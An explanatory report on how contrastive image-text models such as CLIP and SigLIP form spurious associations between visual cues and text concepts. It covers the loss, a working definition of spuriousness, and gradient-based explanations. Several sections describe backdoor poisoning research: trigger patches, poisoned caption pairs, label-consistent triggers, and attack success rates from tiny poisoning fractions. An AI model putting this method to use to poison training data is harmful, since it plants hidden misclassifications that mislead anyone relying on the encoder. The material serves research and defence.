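# Spurious associations between image cues and text concepts in contrastive models such as CLIP

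## How contrastive training puts images and text in one space

A contrastive image-text model is a pair of neural networks, one for pictures and one for text, that learn from captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar numerical codes. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. The training uses captions from the web instead of hand-made labels, so the model associates pictures with whatever words tend to accompany them, and some of those associations are accidents of the data. If a background, a watermark or a small coloured patch often appears with captions about one thing, the model can give every picture with that feature a code close to the codes for that thing. Researchers call this a spurious association. Some arise by chance and others because someone deliberately altered the training data, but the model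 learns both kinds through the same training objective.

### Pairs, encoders and directions

For the original model, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and article names from the English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query so that no subject swamped the rest. Their first attempt trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. This went slowly, since people write all sorts of things next to a photograph. An easier task worked better: given a batch of images and a batch of captions, pick out which caption belongs to which image. Compared with predicting the caption as an unordered bag of words, the matching task made learning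 to recognise ImageNet classes about four times as efficient. (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and most of the experiments below use it as their test.)

Each of the two networks, called encoders, turns its input into a list of numbers. A final linear step gives both lists the same number of entries, and the model then rescales each list, treated as a vector, to length one. The resulting vector is called an *embedding*, and the space containing both image and text embeddings is the *joint embedding space*. Because embeddings differ only in direction, the natural measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, called the *cosine similarity*, which for unit-length vectors equals their inner product. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The squared distance between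 two embeddings is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so more similar embeddings are closer together.

### The loss

A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of an image with a caption, and only N of them are real. The *contrastive loss* is the number that training tries to make small, and it falls when the real combinations have high similarity and the others have low similarity. Write x for an image embedding, y for a caption embedding, and τ for a positive number called the temperature. The loss, in the form that Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, print it (the letters differ), is

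$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{x_i\cdot y_k/\tau}}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{x_k\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right)$$

The left-hand sum compares each image with every caption in the batch. Each fraction is a *softmax*, which turns a row of similarities into probabilities that add up to one. The loss for each image is the negative logarithm of the probability of its true caption.

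Suppose a batch holds three image-caption pairs, and the first image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 and 0.05 with the other two. The calculation below uses a temperature of 0.07.

| Caption | Similarity | Divided by 0.07 | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its own | 0.30 | 4.29 | 72.7 | 0.92 |
| second image's | 0.10 | 1.43 | 4.2 | 0.05 |
| third image's | 0.05 | 0.71 | 2.0 | 0.03 |

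The true caption gets a probability of about 0.92, so the loss for this row is −log 0.92, or about 0.08. If all three captions had equal probabilities, the loss would be log 3, or about 1.10.

The right-hand sum compares each caption with every image, and its loss for a pair can differ from the left-hand sum's. Suppose the first two images show similar street scenes, and the first caption has similarity 0.25 with the second image and 0.05 with the third. The caption's own image then gets a probability of only 0.66, and the loss is about 0.42. The first image is easy to match to its caption, but the caption is vague enough to fit the second image too. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce the average of the two halves.

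The temperature sets how much a given difference in similarity affects the probabilities. For the row in the table, the true caption would have a probability of only 0.38 at a temperature of 1, but almost 1 at 0.01. Some scaling is necessary because the similarity of unit-length vectors cannot exceed 1. Radford and colleagues trained with batches of 32,768 pairs. At a temperature of 1, even if the true caption matched the image perfectly and every wrong caption pointed in exactly the opposite direction, the true caption's probability would be only about 0.0002. They let the model learn the temperature along with its other parameters, starting from the equivalent of 0.07, and capped the scaling factor 1/τ at 100 because training became unstable without a cap.

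Larger batches also make the task harder. The similarity of 0.30 that gives the true caption a high probability against two other captions would give it a probability of only about 0.002 against 32,767 captions that all had similarity zero. In a large batch, the loss therefore keeps rewarding any image feature that further raises the similarity to the true caption.

The loss treats every caption from another pair as wrong for the image, an assumption that is sometimes false. A large batch may contain two photographs of bananas, each with a caption that would suit the other, and the loss still pushes each photograph away from the other's caption. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, call the assumption "usually noisy and imperfect", though the method evidently works despite it.

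### From similarity to classification

A trained contrastive model can sort images into classes that were not labels in its training, which is called *zero-shot classification*. Someone writes a short text for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}." with the class name filled in. The text encoder turns each text into an embedding, the image encoder does the same for the picture, and the model picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. This is the row calculation from the table with class descriptions in place of captions. The temperature changes the probabilities but not which class ranks first. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a generator of classifiers because its class embeddings serve as the weights of an ordinary linear classifier, which can be computed once and reused for every image.

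The wording of the text prompt affects accuracy somewhat. A class name alone can be ambiguous (ImageNet uses "crane" for both the machine and the bird), and captions in the training data are rarely a single word. Placing the class name in a simple template raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over using the name alone, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5 points. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images.

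A zero-shot classifier can exploit a spurious correlation that its pretraining data and the test data share. It chooses a class by the total similarity between image and text, regardless of which part of the picture produced that similarity. Radford and colleagues note the risk in a footnote to their explanation of why CLIP held up better than ImageNet-trained models on unusual versions of the same classes. They argue, roughly, that a zero-shot model should avoid shortcuts in the test set because it has never trained on that set.

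A *linear probe* uses CLIP's image encoder without the text encoder. The experimenter keeps the image encoder's weights fixed, runs labelled images through it, and fits a linear classifier to the resulting features. On ImageNet, this raised CLIP's accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4%, while average accuracy on seven sets of naturally shifted images fell slightly. Because the encoder's weights are fixed, a probe can reweight its features but cannot change how the encoder computes them.

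### A patch and a banana

Planted associations give the clearest view of what a model can learn from the contrastive loss, because the experimenter knows exactly what went into the data. Bansal and colleagues paste a small patch onto a few training images of things unrelated to bananas and replace the captions with ones such as "a photo of a banana". The patch is the *trigger*, a cue added so that the model ties it to a chosen concept, and banana is the *target concept*. An image-caption pair altered this way is a *poisoned pair*. The rest of the training set and the training procedure stay the same.

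If the planting works, the model has a *backdoor*. It classifies a picture of a dog correctly, but labels the same picture a banana when the patch is added. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) first showed this for CLIP-type models, and distinguished it from a narrower result in which the model misclassifies one particular image chosen in advance. A backdoor has to work on pictures that were never in the training set, so it reveals more about what the model has learned. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs was enough to create a backdoor that worked about half the time.

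Two measures describe the outcome. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. *Attack success rate* is the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the target concept once the trigger is added. If the target concept is "banana", the second measure excludes images of bananas, because the model is right to label them "banana" even with the trigger present. Excluding them hardly changes the rate in a test with 1,000 classes of equal size, but it would in a test with five or ten.

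Bansal and colleagues trained a model on a poisoned copy of Conceptual Captions (CC3M), which contains about three million captioned images from the web, and tested it zero-shot on ImageNet. Its accuracy on clean images was 19.06%, and the attack success rate was 99.94%. CLIP's accuracy is 76.2%, but its training set has more than 100 times as many pairs as CC3M. Carlini and Terzis also trained on CC3M and found no statistically significant loss of zero-shot accuracy in any of their poisoned models. Someone who tested only ordinary images would therefore have no reason to suspect poisoning.

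Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could succeed in zero-shot classification but fail when they fitted a linear probe to the same encoder, and they left the reason open. The attack success rate therefore depends on both the encoder and how it is used for classification.

### The sigmoid variant, and where these encoders work now

Many newer models replace the softmax with a simpler loss. SigLIP, by Zhai and colleagues, classifies each combination of an image and a caption separately as a match or a mismatch. The model multiplies the similarity by a learned scale t, adds a learned bias b, and converts the result to a probability with a sigmoid function. The probabilities for different captions don't have to sum to 1, as they do with softmax. Because nearly all combinations in a batch are mismatches, b starts at −10, so that the untrained model gives almost all of them a low probability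 of matching. The sigmoid loss did clearly better than softmax with batches below about 16,000 pairs, but the gap closed with larger batches.

At test time, SigLIP works much as CLIP does. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), the usual practice is still to compute zero-shot probabilities with a softmax over the candidate classes. The bias is the same for every class, so it cancels out. Carlini and Terzis and Bansal and colleagues all used CLIP's softmax loss in their experiments, so applying their figures to SigLIP requires an argument about what the two losses have in common.

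The question matters in practice because many larger systems now use encoders of this family to process images. Among them are multimodal language models, which are language models that also accept images, usually through a ready-made image encoder and a small connecting network. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 such models from 70 image encoders and three language models, and ranked them by average score on eleven benchmarks. Versions of SigLIP 2 took the first eleven places, and OpenAI's original CLIP encoder ranked 25th. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), SigLIP 2 adds self-distillation and masked prediction to SigLIP's sigmoid training method, so its training is no longer purely contrastive. The language models all had under two billion parameters, and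 the ranking might look different with large ones.

Yang and colleagues kept every image encoder frozen throughout, which is also common outside benchmarks. The SigLIP image encoder in Google's Gemma 3 stayed frozen while the language model trained, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), and the navigation system in *Anticipate Before Acting* (2026) also keeps SigLIP frozen. For image search, *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) discards SigLIP 2's text encoder and compares product photographs by their image embeddings alone. In all these cases, the image encoder is unchanged since the end of its own training, so it responds in the same way to any cue that training tied to a concept. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) instead describes an image encoder that starts from the published SigLIP 2 weights and trains further, first alone on images of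 varying resolution and later together with the language model on roughly two trillion tokens of mixed text and image data.

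## What makes an association between a cue and a concept spurious

Most of the links that contrastive training forms between images and words are ones users want. For example, photographs with waves get embeddings near captions about the sea. Training linked the patch to "banana" in the same way, so we can't tell whether a link is a fault from how it formed.

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other, for instance because both depend on a third. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word this way. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on causality. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that a correlation fails on new data. In 104 papers the objection was that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it does harm, and in 53 that a human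 would not use it (a paper can count more than once). The causal definition would also label some useful correlations spurious. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase governs both, so neither causes the other, but someone who knows how bright the night is can still predict the tide reasonably well.

### A working definition

The working definition below is this report's own. A cue *a*, which a model has learned from its training pairs, has a spurious association with a concept *c* if

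- adding *a* to an image raises the image's similarity to *c* on average, by more than it raises the similarity to other concepts (the *similarity condition*), and
- *a* is no evidence for *c* in the intended use of the model (the *evidence condition*).

The average rise in similarity is

$$A(a,c)=\mathbb{E}\big[s(x\text{ with }a,\;c)-s(x,\;c)\big]$$

Here s(x, c) is the cosine similarity between image x and a text for c, and E is the average over a set of test images. Those images should show things other than c, because a photograph of a banana is already close to the text "banana" and a patch can't move it much closer.

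The comparison with other concepts rules out changes that raise every similarity alike. Suppose a set of dog photographs has these average similarities (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Plain photographs | With a patch | Brightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| banana | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| bicycle | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The patch has an A of 0.19 for "banana" and a negative A for the other two. Brightening has an A of 0.02 for all three, so it has no particular link to bananas even though its A is positive. This conclusion depends on the comparison concepts. If they had been only "plantain" and "yellow fruit", the patch might have raised all the similarities almost equally and looked harmless.

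An association can exist without changing any classification. A weaker cue that raised the similarity score for "banana" from 0.12 to 0.18 and left "dog" at 0.28 would also meet the similarity condition. The model would still label the photographs "dog", so the attack success rate would be close to zero.

The evidence condition applies to the pictures the model will be used on, not its training data. It requires P(c | a) ≤ P(c), meaning that pictures with the cue a show the concept c no more often than pictures in general do. If the user already knows something about a picture, such as where it came from, both probabilities should be conditional on that knowledge.

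The nearest precedent is *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021). It informally calls a correlation spurious when a model depends on a factor in the input that an analyst considers irrelevant, and it tests for this by changing that factor and observing the output. Its formal requirement is stricter than a small A, because the prediction must stay the same for practically every input, whatever value the irrelevant factor takes. A is only an average, so it would be zero for a cue that raised the similarity for half the images and lowered it equally for the other half.

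### What the definition excludes

The *modality gap* is a general offset between image embeddings and text embeddings. The two groups occupy different regions of the joint embedding space, so even a well-matched image and caption lie some way apart. The offset has nothing to do with any particular cue, and it drops out of the measurement. Write each image embedding as the mean of all image embeddings, m, plus a remainder u, and each text embedding as the mean of all text embeddings, n, plus a remainder v. If u′ is the remainder for the image with the cue, then

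$$A(a,c)=\mathbb{E}[u'-u]\cdot n+\mathbb{E}[u'-u]\cdot v_c$$

The image mean m cancels because it is the same with and without the cue. The term containing n is the same for every concept, so it cancels when A for "banana" is compared with A for "dog" or "bicycle".

A memorised image, which Carlini and Terzis treat as a narrower result than a backdoor, fails the similarity condition for a different reason. The wrong pairs share a whole picture, whereas the pairs behind a backdoor share only a patch. The model learns something about that picture, but it learns no cue that someone could add to other pictures to move them towards the concept as well.

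Adversarial perturbations are harder to separate. An *adversarial perturbation* is a slight change to an image that someone computes from a trained model to make it misclassify the image. The model's training data can be ordinary. With a trigger, someone picks the patch before training, and the model then learns from the training pairs to associate that patch with a concept.

However, some adversarial perturbations exploit patterns that the model learned from its training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered each training image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to another class, relabelled it with that class, and trained a new classifier on the results. The new labels looked wrong to humans, but the new classifier still did well on ordinary test images, so the alterations must have contained patterns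 that correlate with those classes in ordinary data.

This isn't true of all perturbations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, compared ordinary perturbations with ones designed not to fool copies of the model trained from different random starting weights. Under random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, the ordinary perturbations kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, compared with about 4% for the non-transferring ones, for which the model usually went back to the right answer. Crawford and colleagues regard the non-transferring perturbations as blind spots of one set of weights, and think the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

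Their comparison also helps with patches that act like triggers in models nobody has poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes such patches, found by searching through classifiers. A patch like this can meet both conditions of the working definition, apart from the requirement that the model learned the cue from its training pairs. Retraining the model from a different random start would help to test that requirement, because a patch that still works was probably learned from the data. However, Crawford and colleagues ran their tests on classifiers of small images, and retraining a large contrastive model just to check a patch would be expensive.

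*Shortcut* is the usual word for a similar fault in classifiers with fixed labels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious correlation as a pairing of a class label with an attribute that does not predict it. Both definitions suit a model whose possible answers are known in advance, but a contrastive model's possible answers change with each user's list of classes. A patch linked to "banana" may have no visible effect when the classes are car makes, but the link remains in the image encoder.

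### Six cases

The association between the patch and "banana" is easy to identify as spurious, because the patch moves pictures towards that concept but can be pasted onto a picture of anything. Bansal and colleagues measured the movement for a related trigger, a pattern blended invisibly into the picture. In the poisoned model, the average squared distance between a picture and its triggered copy was 1.62, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.19. In a model trained on clean data, the distance was 0.4, a similarity of 0.80. These figures show that the trigger moves pictures a long way, but finding out where they end up requires the similarity to "banana" or the classification results.

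A *label-consistent trigger* is a patch added only to pictures whose captions already name the target concept. Bansal and colleagues added one to 1,500 pictures whose true captions contained "banana" and left the captions unchanged. No pair in the training set was false, but the backdoor still worked on most test images. The patch was strong evidence for bananas within the altered training data. The association is still spurious because the evidence condition applies to the pictures the model is used on, where the patch can appear in a picture of a dog.

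In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet's training set and kept the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the classifier towards "cat". Adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to produce "tennis ball" without any change to the training set. They conclude that, without assumptions about what natural images look like, nothing in the data distinguishes a planted trigger from an ordinary feature. The working definition therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone planted the cue.

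A photographer who mostly photographs horses might put the same watermark on every picture. The captions mention horses, so a model may learn to embed any image with the watermark near "horse". Among web pictures in general, the watermark is evidence of a horse, so by the definition the association isn't spurious there. It becomes spurious when the photographer switches to weddings, even though the encoder hasn't changed.

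Bell and Wang discuss a real case of this kind, from a 2018 study of pneumonia in chest X-rays by Zech and colleagues. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image, and its position differs slightly between hospitals. The classifier used the token to predict how common the disease was. The token carries information within those hospitals, but a doctor who reads a scan normally knows which hospital it came from and has some idea how common pneumonia is there. The token adds nothing to that knowledge, so the association is spurious for this use even at the original hospitals.

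Snow is evidence of a polar bear in some sets of photographs but not in others. Suppose one web photograph in 1,000 shows a polar bear, 90% of those contain snow, and 5% of all web photographs do. A snowy photograph then has a 1.8% chance of showing a polar bear, 18 times the usual chance, so ignoring snow would discard useful information. In the Arctic winter, every picture from an automatic camera contains snow, so its presence doesn't help to tell which ones show polar bears. A model that links snow to polar bears will still shift every picture of a fox or a dog slightly towards "polar bear".

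A contrastive model might mistake an apple for an iPod if a note reading "iPod" is stuck to it. The word appears on product boxes, in adverts and in captions, so the model has plenty of opportunity to link it to the product. In a catalogue of electronics, the written word is good evidence of the product, so the link isn't spurious there, even if the model gets this apple wrong. With the apple, the model has given the writing more weight than the fruit. The working definition fails to cover such cases, where real evidence gets too much weight. If users expect people to stick misleading notes on things, the word may stop being evidence at all, which would make the association spurious under the definition.

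Finally, the cue may be in the caption. Suppose a web shop ends every caption for its shoes with "free delivery". Adding that phrase to an unrelated text may then raise the text's similarity to pictures of shoes, and someone who searches for "lamp, free delivery" may get shoes. The definition also applies here, except that the cue is added to texts and similarity is measured against images of the concept. Carlini and Terzis explain that a contrastive model can fit a wrongly captioned picture by moving the picture's embedding, the caption's embedding, or both, whereas a fixed-label classifier can only change how it treats the picture. They confirmed that poisoning can affect the text encoder too, though they focused on the image encoder.

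### Is context spurious?

Researchers often treat backgrounds as spurious without asking what the model is for. *SAGE* (2025) describes how a caption such as "a photo of a landbird" names only the bird, so the model may align the words with the land behind it instead of with the bird's own features. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masks regions of a picture and records how CLIP's prediction changes. In one of its examples, CLIP recognises a water ouzel by the surrounding water. A birdwatcher would use the water too, and might be right to, since water ouzels live along streams.

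The objection is especially strong for contrastive models, because the captions they learn from describe more than the main object, including colour, style and background (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023, *PerceptionCLIP*). Bell and Wang discuss a picture from ImageNet's "tench" class in which an angler poses with a fish. ImageNet has labels for "tench" and "scuba diver" but not "angler", so by the usual standard only the pixels of the fish are relevant. But someone captioning the photograph would surely mention the person. On this view, "spurious" describes a mismatch between a model and a task, so an embedding cannot be spurious in itself. Veitch and colleagues take a similar position and leave each analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious for a given use.

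Some experimental results fit this view. In *Spurious Feature Eraser*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that CLIP has learned both the features a task needs and misleading ones, and that errors come from how the task uses them. CLIP tended to label spiders photographed on beaches as crabs. When they removed the background, its accuracy on these photos rose from about 42% to 90%. An and colleagues changed only the text, adding a description of the context, such as "upside-down", to each class prompt. Across 13 kinds of altered ImageNet pictures, a correct description raised accuracy by an average of 1.16 percentage points. But a meaningless string of characters raised it by 0.64 points, so over half the gain may have had nothing to do with context.

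The objection is correct that whether an association is spurious depends on the use, and the evidence condition already refers to the use. The similarity condition does not depend on the use, because A has a definite value for a given model, set of test images and list of comparison concepts. A zoologist and a picture editor can agree that adding snow raises similarity to "polar bear" by, say, 0.04, and still disagree about whether that is a problem.

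Once someone has named the use, the evidence condition can be checked by counting, for example, how often snowy pictures in that use contain polar bears. Bell and Wang therefore go a little too far when they write that spuriousness seems to be "in the eye of the beholder", because the beholder chooses only the use. Counting doesn't settle questions of harm. Most nurses are women, so a model that treats a woman in a picture as a cue for "nurse" is relying on real evidence, and by the working definition the association isn't spurious. There may still be excellent reasons to stop the model from relying on it, but they have to rest on the harm.

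A measurement can be hard to interpret if it ignores how the model will be used. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) search a set of images with a text query and compare how often each attribute appears in the top results with how often it appears in the whole set. They call any over-represented attribute a positive spurious association. When they searched a set of faces for "person", Asian women's share of one model's top results was about 19 percentage points higher than their share of the set. Every image in that set shows a person, so no attribute can be evidence for "person", and the evidence condition holds automatically. Smiling faces were over-represented in the results for "good", but an editor illustrating good news might want them, so whether that association is spurious depends on the use. The counts also can't show whether the similarity condition holds, because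 smiling faces may differ from the others in pose or lighting. Separating these effects would require comparing the same face with and without the smile.

Such comparisons are easy when the cue is a patch, because adding it leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Adding snow behind a bear means repainting half the photograph, which may also change the light and colours. A then measures the effect of the whole edit, not just the snow.

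## How the contrastive loss ties a cue to a concept

The patch is the same in every poisoned training pair, while the rest of the picture varies. Training adjusts both encoders slightly after every batch. Adjustments that recur across pairs add up, and the others largely cancel. This explains fairly well why a model can learn the patch, though it is harder to explain why it learns one that appears in only one picture in ten thousand.

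### The pull on one image

Take the image-to-text half of the loss and a single image embedding x_j. If p_jk is the probability that the softmax gives to caption k for this image, the image's loss is

$$\ell_j=-\log p_{jj}=-\frac{x_j\cdot y_j}{\tau}+\log\sum_k e^{x_j\cdot y_k/\tau}$$

Differentiating the first term with respect to x_j gives −y_j/τ. The second term gives the sum of all the caption embeddings, each weighted by its probability, divided by τ. Together,

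$$\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial x_j}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(y_j-\sum_k p_{jk}\,y_k\Big)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pulls the image embedding towards its own caption and away from the weighted average of all the captions in the batch. Because the probabilities add up to one, the bracket equals the sum of p_jk(y_j − y_k) over the wrong captions. For the first image in the earlier three-pair example, this is 0.05(y₁ − y₂) + 0.03(y₁ − y₃).

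The pull almost disappears when the model already matches an image to its caption with near certainty. Anything the true caption shares with its competitors also cancels, so if every caption in a batch ended in "stock photo", those words would contribute nothing to the pull.

The caption-to-image half of the loss adds a pull of the same form with different weights. Because the model rescales embeddings to length one, only the part of the pull perpendicular to x_j has an effect. The formula is exact for any encoder, but it describes how the loss would change if the embedding could move freely. In practice, training changes the encoder's parameters, which also moves the embeddings of many other images.

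### What many pairs have in common

A simple case shows how a pull on one image carries over to others. Suppose the image encoder only multiplies an image's features h by a matrix W, and ignore the rescaling. Write g_j for the bracket above. Each image then changes W by a multiple of g_j h_jᵀ. In a poisoned picture, the features are those of the patch, d, plus those of everything else, r_j. After training on n poisoned pairs, adding the patch to a new picture moves its embedding further than before, by a multiple of

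$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j\,(h_j\cdot d)=|d|^2\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j+\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j\,(r_j\cdot d)$$

The first sum on the right side has the same factor |d|² for every pair, so the pulls on the patch add up. In the second sum, the factor r_j·d depends on how much the rest of each picture resembles the patch, and its sign varies from pair to pair if the pictures are unrelated to the patch. For 300 pairs, contributions of size 1 add up to 300 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 17, the square root of 300, if their signs are random.

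The captions average in the same way. One may mention a monkey and another a fruit bowl, but all mention a banana. The average of the g_j therefore points towards what the captions share, and away from the captions that the model currently gives some probability, so the patch becomes tied to the concept rather than to any one caption.

Poisoned pictures also pull the features of their other contents towards the wrong concept. A poisoned picture of a bicycle pulls bicycle features towards "banana", but thousands of ordinary bicycle pictures pull them towards "bicycle". Ordinary pictures don't contain the patch, so they don't correct its association with "banana".

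In a deep network, the features also change during training, so the sum no longer separates as neatly. The averaging argument is still plausible if pictures with the patch change the parameters in similar ways, but the gradient formula alone doesn't prove that they do.

### Why the image encoder changes

Carlini and Terzis argue that varied captions make the model unlikely to fit the poisoned pairs by moving the banana captions towards the assorted pictures instead. They start with one image paired with many captions, where changing the image's embedding is simpler than learning a new embedding for every caption. In a backdoor attack, the pictures vary too, and the shared patch takes the place of the single image.

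Ordinary data may add to the effect. Suppose half of the captions that mention bananas accompany real bananas. Moving the word towards patched pictures would worsen its fit with the real bananas, but moving the patch towards the word would not, because the patch appears nowhere else. This only makes moving the patch easier, and both halves of the loss still pull the banana captions slightly towards the patched pictures.

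### A proof for linear encoders

Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*, worked out which image features and text features the loss ties together when both encoders are linear. In slightly different notation from theirs, let h_i be the features of image i and t_i the features of its caption. Two matrices, G and H, turn them into the embeddings Gh_i and Ht_i. Define

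$$S=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,h_i t_i^{\top}-\sum_{i\neq k}\beta_{ik}\,h_i t_k^{\top}\Big)$$

Here β_i is the probability the model gives to wrong matches for pair i, averaged over the two halves of the loss, and β_ik is the same average for the wrong match of image i with caption k. The first sum shows which image features accompany which text features in real pairs. The second sum, which is subtracted, shows the same for mismatched pairs that still get some probability. S is a weighted form of the *cross-covariance matrix*, which lists how strongly each image feature varies with each text feature.

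Nakada and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the gradient of the loss equals the gradient of −tr(GSHᵀ) with S held fixed, where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A *singular value decomposition* splits S into pairs of directions, one among the image features and one among the text features. Each pair has a singular value that measures how strongly its two directions vary together. The encoders therefore change most along the directions with the largest singular values. If the loss also includes a penalty on the size of GᵀH, then for a given S, the best encoders with r outputs keep exactly the r pairs with the largest singular values.

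This analysis differs from CLIP in that the encoders are linear, the similarity is an inner product without rescaling to length one, and the result about the r leading directions needs the penalty. That result also describes the best encoders for a fixed S, but S changes after every step, so a single step can move the encoders along weaker directions too. Nakada and colleagues mention an extension to smooth nonlinear representations, but in their formulation each encoder still multiplies the input by a matrix with entries that may depend nonlinearly on other parameters. They leave systematic tests with nonlinear encoders on larger datasets to future work.

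They also prove that, for a simplified, linear loss, training recovers the features that images and captions really share, even if many pairs are mismatched, provided a fixed fraction of the pairs is correct. The proof assumes that the image and caption in a mismatched pair are independent, so random mismatches average out. Poisoned pairs violate this assumption and don't average out, because all their images contain the patch and all their captions contain the word, so the theorem doesn't rule out backdoors.

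### A trigger and a dog

This example applies the linear result to a rare trigger. Suppose a training set has 3,000,000 image-caption pairs. The trigger appears in 300 images, all captioned "banana", and 300 other captions contain "banana". Dogs appear in 3% of the images, the word "dog" in 2% of the captions, and both in 1.8% of the pairs. Each cue and each word has its own feature, which is 1 when that cue or word is present and 0 otherwise.

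At the start of training, when the model gives every match the same probability, the entries of S are covariances. The covariance of a cue and a word is the share of pairs that contain both, minus the product of their separate shares. For the trigger this is 0.0001 − 0.0001 × 0.0002, or about 0.0001. For the dog it is 0.018 − 0.03 × 0.02, or 0.0174. The table also shows the correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two features' standard deviations, and the *pointwise mutual information*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the two occur together to how often they would by chance. The last row describes a smudge that appears in only one picture, whose caption contains a word that appears in no other caption.

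| Cue and word | Covariance | Correlation | Pointwise mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and "banana" | 0.0001 | 0.71 | 8.5 |
| Dog and "dog" | 0.0174 | 0.73 | 3.4 |
| Smudge and unique word | 0.0000003 | 1.00 | 14.9 |

Covariance at the start of training is a poor guide to what a model eventually learns. The dog is 174 times as strong as the trigger when measured by covariance. If the encoders could keep only the leading directions, thousands of common things would come before the trigger, and a small encoder would never learn it. But the earlier results on CC3M show that real models learn both dogs and planted triggers.

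Correlation seems to fit better. *When to Align, When to Predict* (2026) also analyses linear encoders, but first *whitens* the features, transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Contrastive training then learns the directions in which images and captions are most correlated, as in canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical method. Rarity no longer weakens the trigger's association, which is nearly equal in strength to the dog's. The analysis also allows images and captions to share irrelevant content, and training recovers the relevant content if it has the larger singular values. A planted trigger is shared irrelevant content with a high singular value.

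But correlation also gives the smudge a perfect score, even though a model can't learn from a single image-caption pair whether the unique word goes with the smudge, the background or the whole picture. Ranking by correlation alone would put millions of such coincidences above dogs. How often a cue appears must therefore matter somehow, though less than covariance implies.

### The start of training and its end

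The linear result itself contains part of the answer, because S changes as the model learns. If a_i is 1 when image i contains a cue and c_i is 1 when its caption contains a word, the contribution of the image-to-text half to the entry for that cue and word can be rearranged as

$$S_{ac}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i\,(c_i-\hat c_i)$$

where ĉ_i is the total probability that the model gives to captions containing the word. The entry measures what the model still gets wrong about the word when the cue is present. In the example, 60% of dog pictures have a caption that says "dog". An untrained model gives such captions 2%, so the entry is 0.03 × 0.58, or 0.0174. Once the model gives them 59.7%, the entry has fallen to 0.00009, slightly less than the trigger's 0.0001 if the model has not yet learned the trigger.

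So the dog can dominate early training without preventing the model from learning the trigger later. A dog picture may still be hard to match to its own caption, because about 20 captions in a batch of 1,024 mention dogs. But the model needs other features to tell those captions apart, and the "dog" component they share largely cancels in the gradient on the image embedding.

An encoder with unlimited flexibility would learn the correct probabilities. Training compares each image in a batch with its own caption and many captions from other images. The odds that caption y belongs to image x are therefore proportional to P(y | x)/P(y), and the loss is lowest when the softmax reproduces those odds. The similarity divided by the temperature then equals the logarithm of this ratio, the pointwise mutual information, apart from a constant. The review *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026)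 reports a proof of this result. By this measure, the trigger is tied much more strongly to "banana" than a dog is to "dog", because "banana" is 5,000 times as common as usual in the captions of patched pictures, and "dog" is only 30 times as common as usual in the captions of dog pictures.

A low temperature makes such large ratios easier to represent. CLIP caps 1/τ at 100, where a factor of 5,000 requires a rise in cosine similarity of only 0.085. It is less clear how closely a real model can approach the ideal. The review also reports that embeddings with d dimensions cannot reproduce the pointwise mutual information exactly if the table of values for all pairs has a rank above d + 1 (roughly, if it contains too many independent patterns). *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable 2025 proof that the approximation can be as close as desired, under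 assumptions about smoothness and conditional independence.

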